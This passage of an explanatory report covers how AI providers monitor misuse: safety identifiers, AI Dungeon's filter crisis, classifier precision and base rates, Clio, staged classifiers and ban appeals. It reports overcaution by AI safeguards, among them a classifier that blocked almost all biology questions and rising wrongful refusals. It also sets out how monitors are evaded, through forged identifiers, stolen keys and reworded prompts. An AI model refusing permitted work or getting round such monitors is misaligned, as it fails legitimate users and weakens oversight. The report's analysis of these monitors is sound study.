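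If AFP was right, the suspension moved the bear to a provider whose traffic OpenAI can't see. If Gizmodo was right, OpenAI readmitted the developer after a very short self-audit. PIRG tested the toy again and found it "better behaved", which FoloToy now quotes on its website. R.J. Cross, a co-author of PIRG's report, told CNN that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix", since shops still sold many other AI toys with almost no regulation.

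### Who noticed

| Case | Who noticed | What gave it away | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher AI bot | Reddit users | Speed of posting and a leftover label | The developer blocked the bot | The account stopped posting; its operator remained unknown |
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft's incident team | Sexualised images made with a stolen key | Microsoft revoked keys and sued | More stolen keys appeared after the first revocation |
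| Kumma | A consumer group | Tests of the toy | OpenAI suspended the developer | The bear was back on sale within about a week |

Outsiders noticed the Reddit bot and the bear because anyone could read the posts and anyone with $99 could buy the toy. The people using stolen keys didn't need to make their work public, and the provider noticed them instead. If somebody uses a developer's writing assistant to draft fraudulent emails, an outsider may see the emails but can't easily trace them to the application. Only the developer and the provider can see them being written, and the provider usually can't tell that one person is writing them all.

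### An identifier for each end user

A developer can solve that last problem by telling the provider which requests come from the same person. Under OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the developer hashes each user's name or email address and attaches the result to the user's requests as a "safety identifier". Hashing turns text into a random-looking string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, but nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the address. OpenAI can therefore see that one person sent forty requests without learning who that person is.

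Suppose an application has 10,000 users who each send five requests a day, or 50,000 in all. A bot that posts once a minute adds 1,440 requests, less than 3% of the total, which the provider could easily mistake for a busy day. With an identifier for each user, the provider would see one user sending 288 times as many requests as the average. It could also read that user's requests together, which may reveal a plan that isn't clear from any single message. It could then alert the developer or block that user without interrupting anyone else's access.

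User identifiers would have helped Philosopher AI only if its visitors had had to log in. For visitors who don't log in, OpenAI suggests sending a session identifier, which is much weaker evidence because one person can have many sessions. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a developer whose product uses both text and voice must send the same value to each, or one user will look like two.

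A stable identifier reduces privacy even though OpenAI never receives the email address, because it lets the provider connect everything a person has written in an application over months. This helps find misuse, but a person who confides in a counselling app may not want the company behind the model to have such a record. People also mention their names, employers and illnesses in their messages, so the record may identify them even without the email address.

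A plain hash of an email address also protects people less than it seems to. Anyone who already knows the address can hash it and look for a match. If two developers hash the same address in the same way, they get the same identifier, which the provider could use to follow the person between their applications. A developer can prevent both by mixing in a secret value before hashing, but the provider would then be unable to recognise a banned user in another developer's application.

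A blocked user can still return with a new email address. OpenAI advises developers to make users register, and notes that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further. Asking for either card means collecting much more personal information than a hash contains, and some honest users will go elsewhere.

All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. Identifiers are optional, so a developer can leave them out. Making them compulsory again would expose developers who send none, but a dishonest developer could still give every user the same identifier or invent a new one for each request. Because the identifiers are hashed, the provider can't check that a real person is behind each one. People who run networks of fraudulent accounts to copy models have an obvious reason to send false identifiers.

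Identifiers would not have helped in the Kumma case, even if FoloToy had sent them faithfully. OpenAI could have used them to find the owner of a particular bear, but the fault was in how FoloToy had built all the bears.

Identifiers fail for a different reason when somebody steals a key. The thief writes the requests and so decides which identifier they carry, if any. If the real customer always sends identifiers, a burst of requests without them is a useful warning, but a careful thief would include them. Protecting the key is a better defence. OpenAI tells developers to revoke an exposed key promptly, and Microsoft advises customers with live products to use its sign-in system instead of keys, or to replace their keys regularly. The customers in the Storm-2139 case had presumably received similar advice, but their keys were still stolen.

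A provider can also watch for a sudden change in how a customer's key is used. If a firm has only ever summarised invoices and its account starts producing pictures of film stars, the provider can see that something is wrong even without an identifier, as long as it knows what the firm normally does. It can learn this from an established customer's past traffic, but for a new customer it has little information except the developer's description of the product. OpenAI stopped collecting these descriptions from most developers in November 2022.

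## AI Dungeon: what monitoring found in 2021

AI Dungeon was already famous when GPT-3 came out, so OpenAI didn't need an application form to find out what the game was for. It is a text adventure in the style of Dungeons & Dragons, in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in December 2019, and it had more than a million players within about two months, according to Utah Business. The first version ran on GPT-2, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

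### A showcase without a filter

In July 2020 Latitude gave paying players Dragon, a version of AI Dungeon based on GPT-3. Latitude's announcement, *AI Dungeon*, describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on data from the game. OpenAI then used AI Dungeon in its marketing to show what GPT-3 could do.

OpenAI also exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that it required most customers to use, as WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported. WIRED gives no reason for the exemption, but a likely one is that the filters would have ruined the game. Latitude later complained that they blocked fantasy violence as well as sex.

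AI Dungeon gave its users about as much freedom as Project December, the chatbot site that OpenAI objected to in 2021. OpenAI raised that objection some months after the trouble with AI Dungeon, which may have made it stricter. Still, in 2020 OpenAI had applied fewer safeguards to AI Dungeon, one of its most open-ended customers, than to the rest.

Even with the game exempt from blocking, OpenAI could have monitored it by running its filter silently on Latitude's traffic and counting how often the filter would have blocked text. Either OpenAI didn't do this or nobody acted on the results, because it told WIRED that it discovered the problem in April 2021 with a new monitoring system.

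Plenty of warnings had appeared by then. Within days of the game's 2019 launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged on Reddit that sexual content had left some players "feeling deeply uncomfortable". From the early months, players also posted that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that removed suggestions containing certain words, but some players found that it improved the erotic writing because the model used euphemisms instead. For a time, Latitude also tried automatically replacing the word "rape" with "respect".

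Walton still preferred to let players avoid what they didn't want to see. In February 2021 he told Utah Business that Latitude did not intend to police players' stories.

### Three accounts of the discovery

OpenAI, Latitude and a former OpenAI employee have each described how the problem came to light. OpenAI gave its account to WIRED in May 2021. Latitude gave its own in a 2023 apology to players, *OpenAI and Filters*. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, wrote about the case in an October 2025 New York Times essay, *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About "Erotica"*, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*.

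| Account | Who noticed | When | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in WIRED | OpenAI, through a new monitoring system | April 2021 | Players typing words that led the game to write sexual stories about children |
| Latitude | Latitude, which then approached OpenAI | Early 2021 | Players publishing such stories |
| Adler, in DT Next | Adler's team at OpenAI | Spring 2021 | Sexual fantasies, some involving children, begun by users or by the model |

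The accounts can be reconciled. Latitude was describing stories that players had published, which anyone browsing the game could find. OpenAI could also see requests from private games, so after Latitude raised the matter, OpenAI's system may well have shown how common such stories were. But OpenAI's statement to WIRED doesn't mention that Latitude raised it, and Latitude wrote its apology after falling out with OpenAI, when it had a reason to share the blame.

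None of the three parties clearly noticed the problem first. Players had been posting about it for more than a year, and WIRED reports that Latitude had already banned some people for sexual content featuring children. Monitoring probably added a sense of scale. In a later interview quoted in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*, Adler recalled that "an uncomfortable amount of this traffic" was turning into sexual fantasies.

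OpenAI acted quickly once it had this evidence, but by then the game had been running on GPT-3 for about nine months. It isn't clear that OpenAI's rules covered the stories. Utah Business describes them as violations of OpenAI's terms of service, while Latitude says OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit them. Latitude's version is plausible because OpenAI's guidelines for developers had no section on content until that November.

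### What a word count can show

The best-known figure in the case came from a security breach. A player called AetherDevSecOps found a flaw that exposed every story in the game, including private ones, and reported it to Latitude. In *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), the player describes downloading all 343,000 adventures created over four days in April, counting words in a portion of them, then deleting the stories. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude confirms the flaw and admits that it took too long to disclose it.

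The player first discarded everything the model had written, along with opening scenarios, copied adventures, multiplayer games and every adventure after a user's fifth. That left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million actions typed by users. The player marked an adventure as explicit if any action contained a word with only a sexual meaning. A broader category, "not safe for work", also included adventures with words that have both innocent and lewd meanings. The explicit category made up 31.4% of the adventures, and the broader one made up 46.3%.

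These numbers are good evidence that many people deliberately used AI Dungeon for sexual stories. The player had removed the model's text, so the model didn't write the words. The sample also predates Latitude's new filter, so players hadn't yet begun to avoid words that might trigger it.

OpenAI's complaint was about stories involving children, but the count doesn't measure how many there were. Matching a list of sexual words doesn't identify who is in a scene or whether they consent. It also doesn't distinguish a player who started a sexual scene from one who typed a rude word while trying to get out of it.

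AetherDevSecOps called the percentages lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. They are lower bounds on the share of adventures containing sexual words, but not necessarily on the share of sexual stories, because one listed word in any typed action was enough to mark the whole adventure. The average adventure in the sample had about 21 typed actions.

The percentages also describe adventures, not people, but accounts of them dropped this distinction almost immediately. AetherDevSecOps then wrote of "almost half of the userbase", and VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that roughly half of the game's content was porn. Latitude could have published better figures from its own records, but it declined to give WIRED any on sexual content.

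### A filter in a hurry

OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude said it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, and that "the risk of getting shut down was real". OpenAI was then Latitude's only supplier of language models. Latitude had 20 employees, and its players were creating about 86,000 adventures a day, based on the four days covered by the leaked data.

Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April 2021 without telling anyone. Players got the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and began to guess why. The next day the company said it was testing a system to stop sexual content involving minors and would continue to allow sexual stories about consenting adults.

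The filter was bad at telling these apart. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning. One player told VICE that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swear word, and had blocked a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye before work. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist, which would explain these mistakes, because ages and children turn up in many harmless stories. VICE also saw text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

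Latitude made these errors much more harmful by letting the system ban people automatically. A ban under a rule against child abuse material is a serious accusation, whereas a warning about a laptop is only a nuisance. Latitude later admitted that some of the banned users should not have lost their accounts. It adjusted the filter over the following weeks, and by June Screen Rant described false flags as the exception.

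### Players' words and the model's words

Some players lost their accounts over text that the model had written, and Latitude conceded in its apology that many players "weren't even at fault for the offending content". Members of the community had found unsafe material in the data that Latitude used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but the offending text kept appearing. After further review, Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data.

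The confusion arises because GPT-3 has no memory of a story. To continue one, the game has to send back the recent text, including whatever the model wrote earlier, along with the player's new action. WIRED mentions players who tried to travel by mounting a dragon and found that the model interpreted "mount" sexually. On the next turn, the game would send the model's sexual scene back to OpenAI as part of the player's request. A filter that reads the whole request would flag it, and the flag would count against a player who had only wanted to ride the dragon.

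The Utah Business reporter judged that most of the pornographic text in the game came from the AI, even when a player had prompted it. She had turned off safe mode and played a princess rescuing her kingdom, and soon had a story she was worried about having on a work computer.

AI Dungeon's records distinguished what players typed from what the model wrote. AetherDevSecOps needed that distinction to discard the model's text, and Latitude could have used it to check whether the player or the model had written an offending sentence before banning anyone. OpenAI would have had more difficulty, since it received the text as one block unless the developer marked the parts.

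Knowing whether the player or the model wrote a sentence doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Players could delete the model's suggestions and steer the story elsewhere, so a player who kept a scene and continued it had chosen to do so. A player could also type only hints and leave the model to write everything explicit. To judge fairly, a reviewer would have to look at how the player responded over several turns, which is hard to automate and requires reading much of a private story.

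### The revolt against manual review

Latitude had staff read private stories. It told players that a reviewer would stop reading if the filter had flagged a story by mistake, but might read the player's other stories if the flag was correct. Walton told VICE that this happened in "very few cases". The reviews continued until August 2021, and Latitude says OpenAI required them.

Many players had treated the game almost as a diary. One man used it to explore fantasies that he couldn't share with his wife. Another player, CabbieCat, had written about being sexually abused as a child, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. CabbieCat compared the new policy to learning that "there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". These players had little reason to expect that anyone would read what they wrote, given what Walton was still saying in February.

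Others worried that the censorship would expand. One player on Discord accepted that almost nobody would mind a ban on underage content, but expected Latitude to keep widening the rules.

Their fear of exposure turned out to be justified. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the excerpts to one contractor at a company called Taskup. OpenAI had hired a data-labelling firm to help it identify sexual text about children, and that firm had used Taskup. Latitude says it did not know or agree that players' stories would be sent to Taskup.

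The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but that information never became public. OpenAI stopped sending the firm samples, which were meant to help build a better detector. Latitude was slow to tell its players about the leak, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI insisted on approving its communications. Players had protested against Latitude's staff reading their stories, but the leak came from someone two companies removed from OpenAI, whom Latitude hadn't known about.

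OpenAI and Latitude still had a strong case for intervening. They were selling a service that wrote sexual scenes about children, sometimes for players who hadn't asked for them, and some players published the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told WIRED that moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, "but not this one". Few of the critics quoted in the press defended such stories, and those who spoke to VICE agreed that Latitude had to moderate.

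Futurism went further and thought the extra caution was justifiable despite the false flags and the loss of privacy. This is less convincing, because a company can stop a model from writing a scene without having anyone read the player's other stories. Human review can also help correct a filter's mistakes or find a person who may be a danger to real children. Finding such a person would be a strong reason to read private text, but Latitude mentions no case in its apology where reviewers did so.

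### How Latitude left OpenAI

Angry players pushed the game's rating in Google's app store down from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, and many looked for an alternative. A new service called NovelAI was building one on GPT-Neo, an open-weight model that OpenAI did not control. NovelAI's Discord server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members within days, before the product reached early testing. Most of them presumably wanted privacy or adult fiction, but anyone who wanted the forbidden stories could move there too.

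In August 2021 Latitude and OpenAI agreed on a compromise. When a request set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to its own model instead of blocking the player. The replies were slower, but players could continue stories that Latitude allowed and OpenAI didn't. The arrangement kept unwanted text off OpenAI's model but didn't stop players from getting it from Latitude's.

Latitude then stopped using OpenAI as its main supplier. It rebuilt one of the game's models on GPT-J, another open-weight model, and set up its systems so they no longer depended on a single company.

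Latitude also stopped punishing players for private stories. Its page *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game now generates several possible replies to each action and shows one that passes a filter. If none passes, the player gets a message and suggestions for continuing. The filter targets text that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude does not penalize players who trigger it, and no human reviews what happened. Staff read private text only if a player asks for support or submits it as feedback, according to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* Published stories still have to follow community rules.

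This suits a game in which the model writes most of the text much better. A player hit by a false positive loses one possible reply instead of an account, and Latitude doesn't have to work out who wrote what. But a person can try to get forbidden scenes a hundred times without anybody noticing. Privacy is also limited. Latitude encrypts stored stories but has to decrypt parts of them for the model, so players' privacy still depends on whoever hosts the model.

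### OpenAI's ban on erotic uses

OpenAI's November 2021 content guidelines went well beyond the stories that had alarmed the company and prohibited adult content in general. The player who had predicted wider rules was right, though OpenAI rather than Latitude set them.

OpenAI blamed unreliable filtering at the time, but Adler gives a different reason for the ban. He writes that his colleagues debated it for months and were worried about some users' intense attachment to chatbots, not about erotica itself. They thought volatile sexual exchanges could endanger people with mental health problems. OpenAI lacked the tools to manage these risks, so it put off allowing erotica. Both reasons may have played a part.

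On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults, saying it had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Adler wrote his essay in response, arguing that Altman had offered little evidence and that OpenAI should regularly publish figures showing whether the problems were getting better.

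The reversal never took effect. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company said it first wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. OpenAI also had trouble telling adults from children, with an age-prediction system that was wrong more than 10% of the time, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). In September, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and OpenAI had set no new launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica.

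## Automatic classifiers and their errors

Latitude's filter for AI Dungeon seems to have matched words against a list, which is why it could flag a mention of a laptop's age. OpenAI and Anthropic train their classifiers on examples, so the classifiers take some account of context and make fewer mistakes of this kind. But because the worst misuse is very rare, a classifier that rarely flags harmless text can still be wrong about almost everyone it flags.

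### Building a classifier

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that scores text for harmful content, and developers can use it to check what their end users write. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built the version it offered at the time.

The classifier scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also gave separate scores for three severe subcategories, which were sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. Each category needs a definition that covers awkward cases. For example, quoting hate speech to criticise it doesn't count as hate, but "I will kill you" counts as violence even in a novel.

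People then label texts according to these definitions, and the classifier learns from the labels. Finding enough harmful text to label is difficult. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% of texts fell into any unwanted category, and 0.03%, or about three in every 10,000, contained threatening hate. OpenAI therefore used an early version of the classifier to select much of what people labelled next. It selected texts that the classifier scored as probably harmful and texts with borderline scores, and added some random ones. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were unwanted. OpenAI started with so few examples of self-harm text that it used GPT-3 to write artificial ones.

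The rarity of unwanted texts also makes it hard to check human labellers. Someone who marked every text in the random sample as harmless would have been right almost 97% of the time. So for each category, OpenAI's auditors rechecked ten texts that people had labelled as unwanted and ten that the classifier gave a more than 50% probability of being unwanted, rather than relying on overall agreement.

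The finished classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each category. Whoever uses it sets a threshold above which text is flagged, and separately decides what to do with flagged text. OpenAI suggests that developers filter the text, send it to a reviewer or take action against the account. A cautious provider might block a reply at a fairly low score but require a much higher score, or several flags, before considering a ban. Even a correct flag can leave people with a hard decision. When OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, it had to decide whether to tell the police, and it did not tell them.

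A classifier can learn false associations from its training examples. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. It also gave text with a # sign a higher score for hate, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial sentences, some about real groups of people and some about things like black blankets, to teach the classifier that naming a group isn't hateful in itself. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages.

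### Precision, recall and rare misuse

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but usually also flags more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision falls. A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall but would be useless, because it wouldn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

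Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all use that is harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles 10 million conversations and 100 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check on everything flagged then keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
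|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

The classifier flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its flags are false. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours, compared with less than 16 after the second check. But the second check would wrongly clear nine or ten dangerous conversations, in addition to the five that the classifier had already missed. It can't recover those five because it only runs on flagged conversations.

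The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. But both might well wrongly flag a student's toxicology homework, especially if the provider trained them on similar examples. If the second check kept half of the false flags instead of 1%, about 5,000 would remain and fewer than 2% of all flags would be correct. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

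The base rate also explains why test scores can mislead. If a test contains 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless conversations, the classifier in the example would flag 950 of the dangerous ones and one of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 99.9%, even though the classifier is the same. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids a common summary score because it varies with how much misuse the test contains. The paper instead reports recall at a threshold where a monitor wrongly flags less than 10% of harmless cases. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a 10% rate would be too high for a provider with 10 million conversations, because it would mean about a million false flags.

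A classifier's flags can also be reliable for one kind of misuse and not for another. Sexual content made up 1.49% of the random sample of OpenAI's traffic in 2022, about fifty times the share of threatening hate. With the error rates from the example, about 93% of flags for sexual content would be right, but only 22% of flags for threatening hate.

### The moderation endpoint since 2022

Markov and colleagues evaluated their classifier on a public test set, using a score that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content but only 0.62 for harassment.

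On OpenAI's own traffic, a version of the classifier trained only on public data scored 0.06 for self-harm, which is close to useless. Artificial examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.62. This suggests that a good classifier needs examples of how people actually use the model, which outside researchers generally can't get.

OpenAI replaced this classifier in September 2024. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the successor as a version of GPT-4o that takes both text and images and is more accurate, especially in languages other than English. It was still the current model in June 2026, when OpenAI published its scores in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Both classifiers' scores appear to come from the same public test data, so comparing them is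 reasonable, though OpenAI may have changed some definitions in between.

| Category | 2022 classifier | 2024 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Threatening hate | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Graphic violence | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.83 |

The new classifier is much better at detecting harassment and violence and slightly worse at detecting hate. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for live traffic, so a developer would have to label a sample of its own traffic to learn how many of its users the endpoint would wrongly flag.

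The endpoint now has 13 categories, including advice on how to commit illegal acts, but none covers spam, propaganda or distillation. Such categories would be hard to add, because the evidence that a product review is fake or a post is propaganda is often that many accounts are producing the same thing.

### Clio and patterns across accounts

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

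1. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. Claude reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and a summary.
4. Clio sorts the groups into broader topics, which an analyst can browse like a map.

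In a test on almost 20,000 artificial chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could cover 10 million for roughly $5,000, far less than paying people to read them.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, analysts see only summaries of grouped conversations. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any summary that still includes private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size.

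Anthropic drops these last two protections when it looks for misuse, so it can trace a suspicious group back to the accounts behind it. A small number of authorised staff can see the results and read flagged conversations. Clio greatly reduces how much people have to read, but somebody still reads private conversations before Anthropic bans anyone because of a pattern.

Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule by itself, so a classifier that examined them one at a time would have been right to pass them all. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. It also found accounts that used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Some of these groups varied their wording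 enough to defeat a simple search for matching text, but Clio grouped their conversations by meaning.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it didn't know what to expect, such as in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material. This was much less dramatic than the deceptive campaigns Anthropic had worried about, although skilled propagandists would also have been harder to spot.

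Clio also helped check Anthropic's existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared the ratings for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged conversations in that group. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to likely classifier errors.

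The classifiers flagged many people who wanted help with a job application, perhaps because a résumé is full of personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security, and statistics for fighting monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

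The 31% figure may differ from the classifiers' recall because some conversations in that group may have broken no rule. The classifiers were also compared against the judgments of another language model, Claude, so the comparison would not have revealed misuse that both missed. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

Clio's main weakness is that it needs many similar conversations to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues admit that it can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse. The 100 dangerous conversations in the earlier example could all be isolated cases like this, if 100 different people each asked about something different.

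### Classifiers on the newest models

For the most dangerous requests, providers can't wait for a pattern to form, so they run classifiers while the model is answering. Anthropic's early version, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, added 23% to the computation required and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both figures considerably by checking in two stages.

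The improved system begins with a probe, a check that takes very little computation because it looks for signs of harmful content in the calculations the model is already doing to produce its answer. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it, and the system combines both results. Since a flag from the probe leads only to this closer examination, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low and accept many false flags. An earlier two-stage version used a small classifier instead of the probe and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

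In a trial on real traffic, the improved system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 5,000 in every 10 million, compared with 38,000 at the old rate. The rate of wrongful refusals in the trial was therefore at most 0.05%, and presumably lower, since some of the flags were probably right. The system cost a fortieth as much to run as an intermediate design that checked every exchange with a large classifier.

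Detection is harder to measure because nobody knows how many people asked for help with such weapons, so Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In more than 1,700 hours, none of them found a method that produced detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Experts outside the paid programme had found one that worked against the earlier two-stage version, though it took them a lot of effort. These tests are good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but they don't measure its recall on ordinary traffic. They also provide little evidence about how well it catches crimes such as fraud, which it wasn't designed to detect.

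Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives in biology. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a classifier blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate honest users, but wanted to release the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for a better classifier. The choice is defensible when a single missed request could contribute to a biological weapon and a false flag means a weaker answer about someone's lab results.

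Honest users also need to know when their request has been rejected or sent to a weaker model. After a backlash in June, Anthropic promised to tell people when it did either, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. People who don't know about a downgrade may think the model is bad at biology. They also can't report the mistake, so the provider loses useful information about false positives.

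In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out more harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses, but it doesn't report how many of these the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy rather than leniency.

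SecureBio, an outside group, measured both kinds of error when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra together with its safeguards. The model and safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But the share of harmless requests they allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The rate of misses roughly halved, while the rate of wrongful refusals rose almost fivefold. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the classifiers alone.

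GPT-6 Astra's monitoring also works in stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's rules decides whether to block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal calculations. If these look suspicious, the system pauses the answer for a separate check, then blocks it or lets it continue.

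OpenAI also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Treating accounts differently makes sense because a classifier's flags are more often right where dangerous conversations are more common. If one conversation in 100 from those accounts were dangerous, instead of one in 100,000, about 91% of the flags from the classifier in the earlier example would be right. But this works only if OpenAI has chosen the right accounts, and an honest security researcher may look a lot like an attacker. OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" in areas where the same knowledge has good and bad uses.

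### What appeals can show about wrongful bans

Anthropic's figures for bans and appeals are the closest thing to a public record of wrongful bans. The oldest row below comes from the company's *Platform Security* (2025), and the others come from its later updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
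| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans did not rise steadily before 2026. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned only 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Appeals have since grown at about the same rate as bans, but the share of appeals that succeed more than tripled between the last two periods in the table.

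Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It may also have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. For example, a person mistaken for a resident of an unsupported country could probably prove the error more easily than someone accused of planning fraud. Anthropic doesn't break down the bans or the successful appeals by reason, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

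The 42,000 successful appeals are less than 0.4% of the bans, but that figure may understate the error rate because more than 96% of the banned accounts produced no appeal. Many of these accounts probably belonged to people running hundreds at once, who had little reason to appeal any one ban. Others may have belonged to honest users who opened a new account, moved to another company's chatbot or didn't think an appeal would work. The number of wrongful bans in six months would be about 42,000 if every unappealed ban was correct, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, but the published figures don't narrow it down much further.

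Even the figure of 42,000 is not a count of wrongful bans, because Anthropic decides the appeals itself and its reviewers may uphold a bad ban or reinstate a guilty user. Some appeals from one period may also concern bans from the period before, or still be undecided. A provider could get a much better estimate by having people who weren't involved in the original decisions review a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. OpenAI's auditors did something similar with labels in 2022. Anthropic's published totals include no error rate from such a check.

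## Covert influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI feared propaganda more than any other misuse when it released GPT-3. A single message is seldom enough to identify propaganda, so OpenAI also employs investigators who look for linked accounts, ban them and publish reports on what the people behind them were doing.

OpenAI's threat reports began in February 2024. By October 2025, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scammers and hackers. A year later, it had exposed 30 influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

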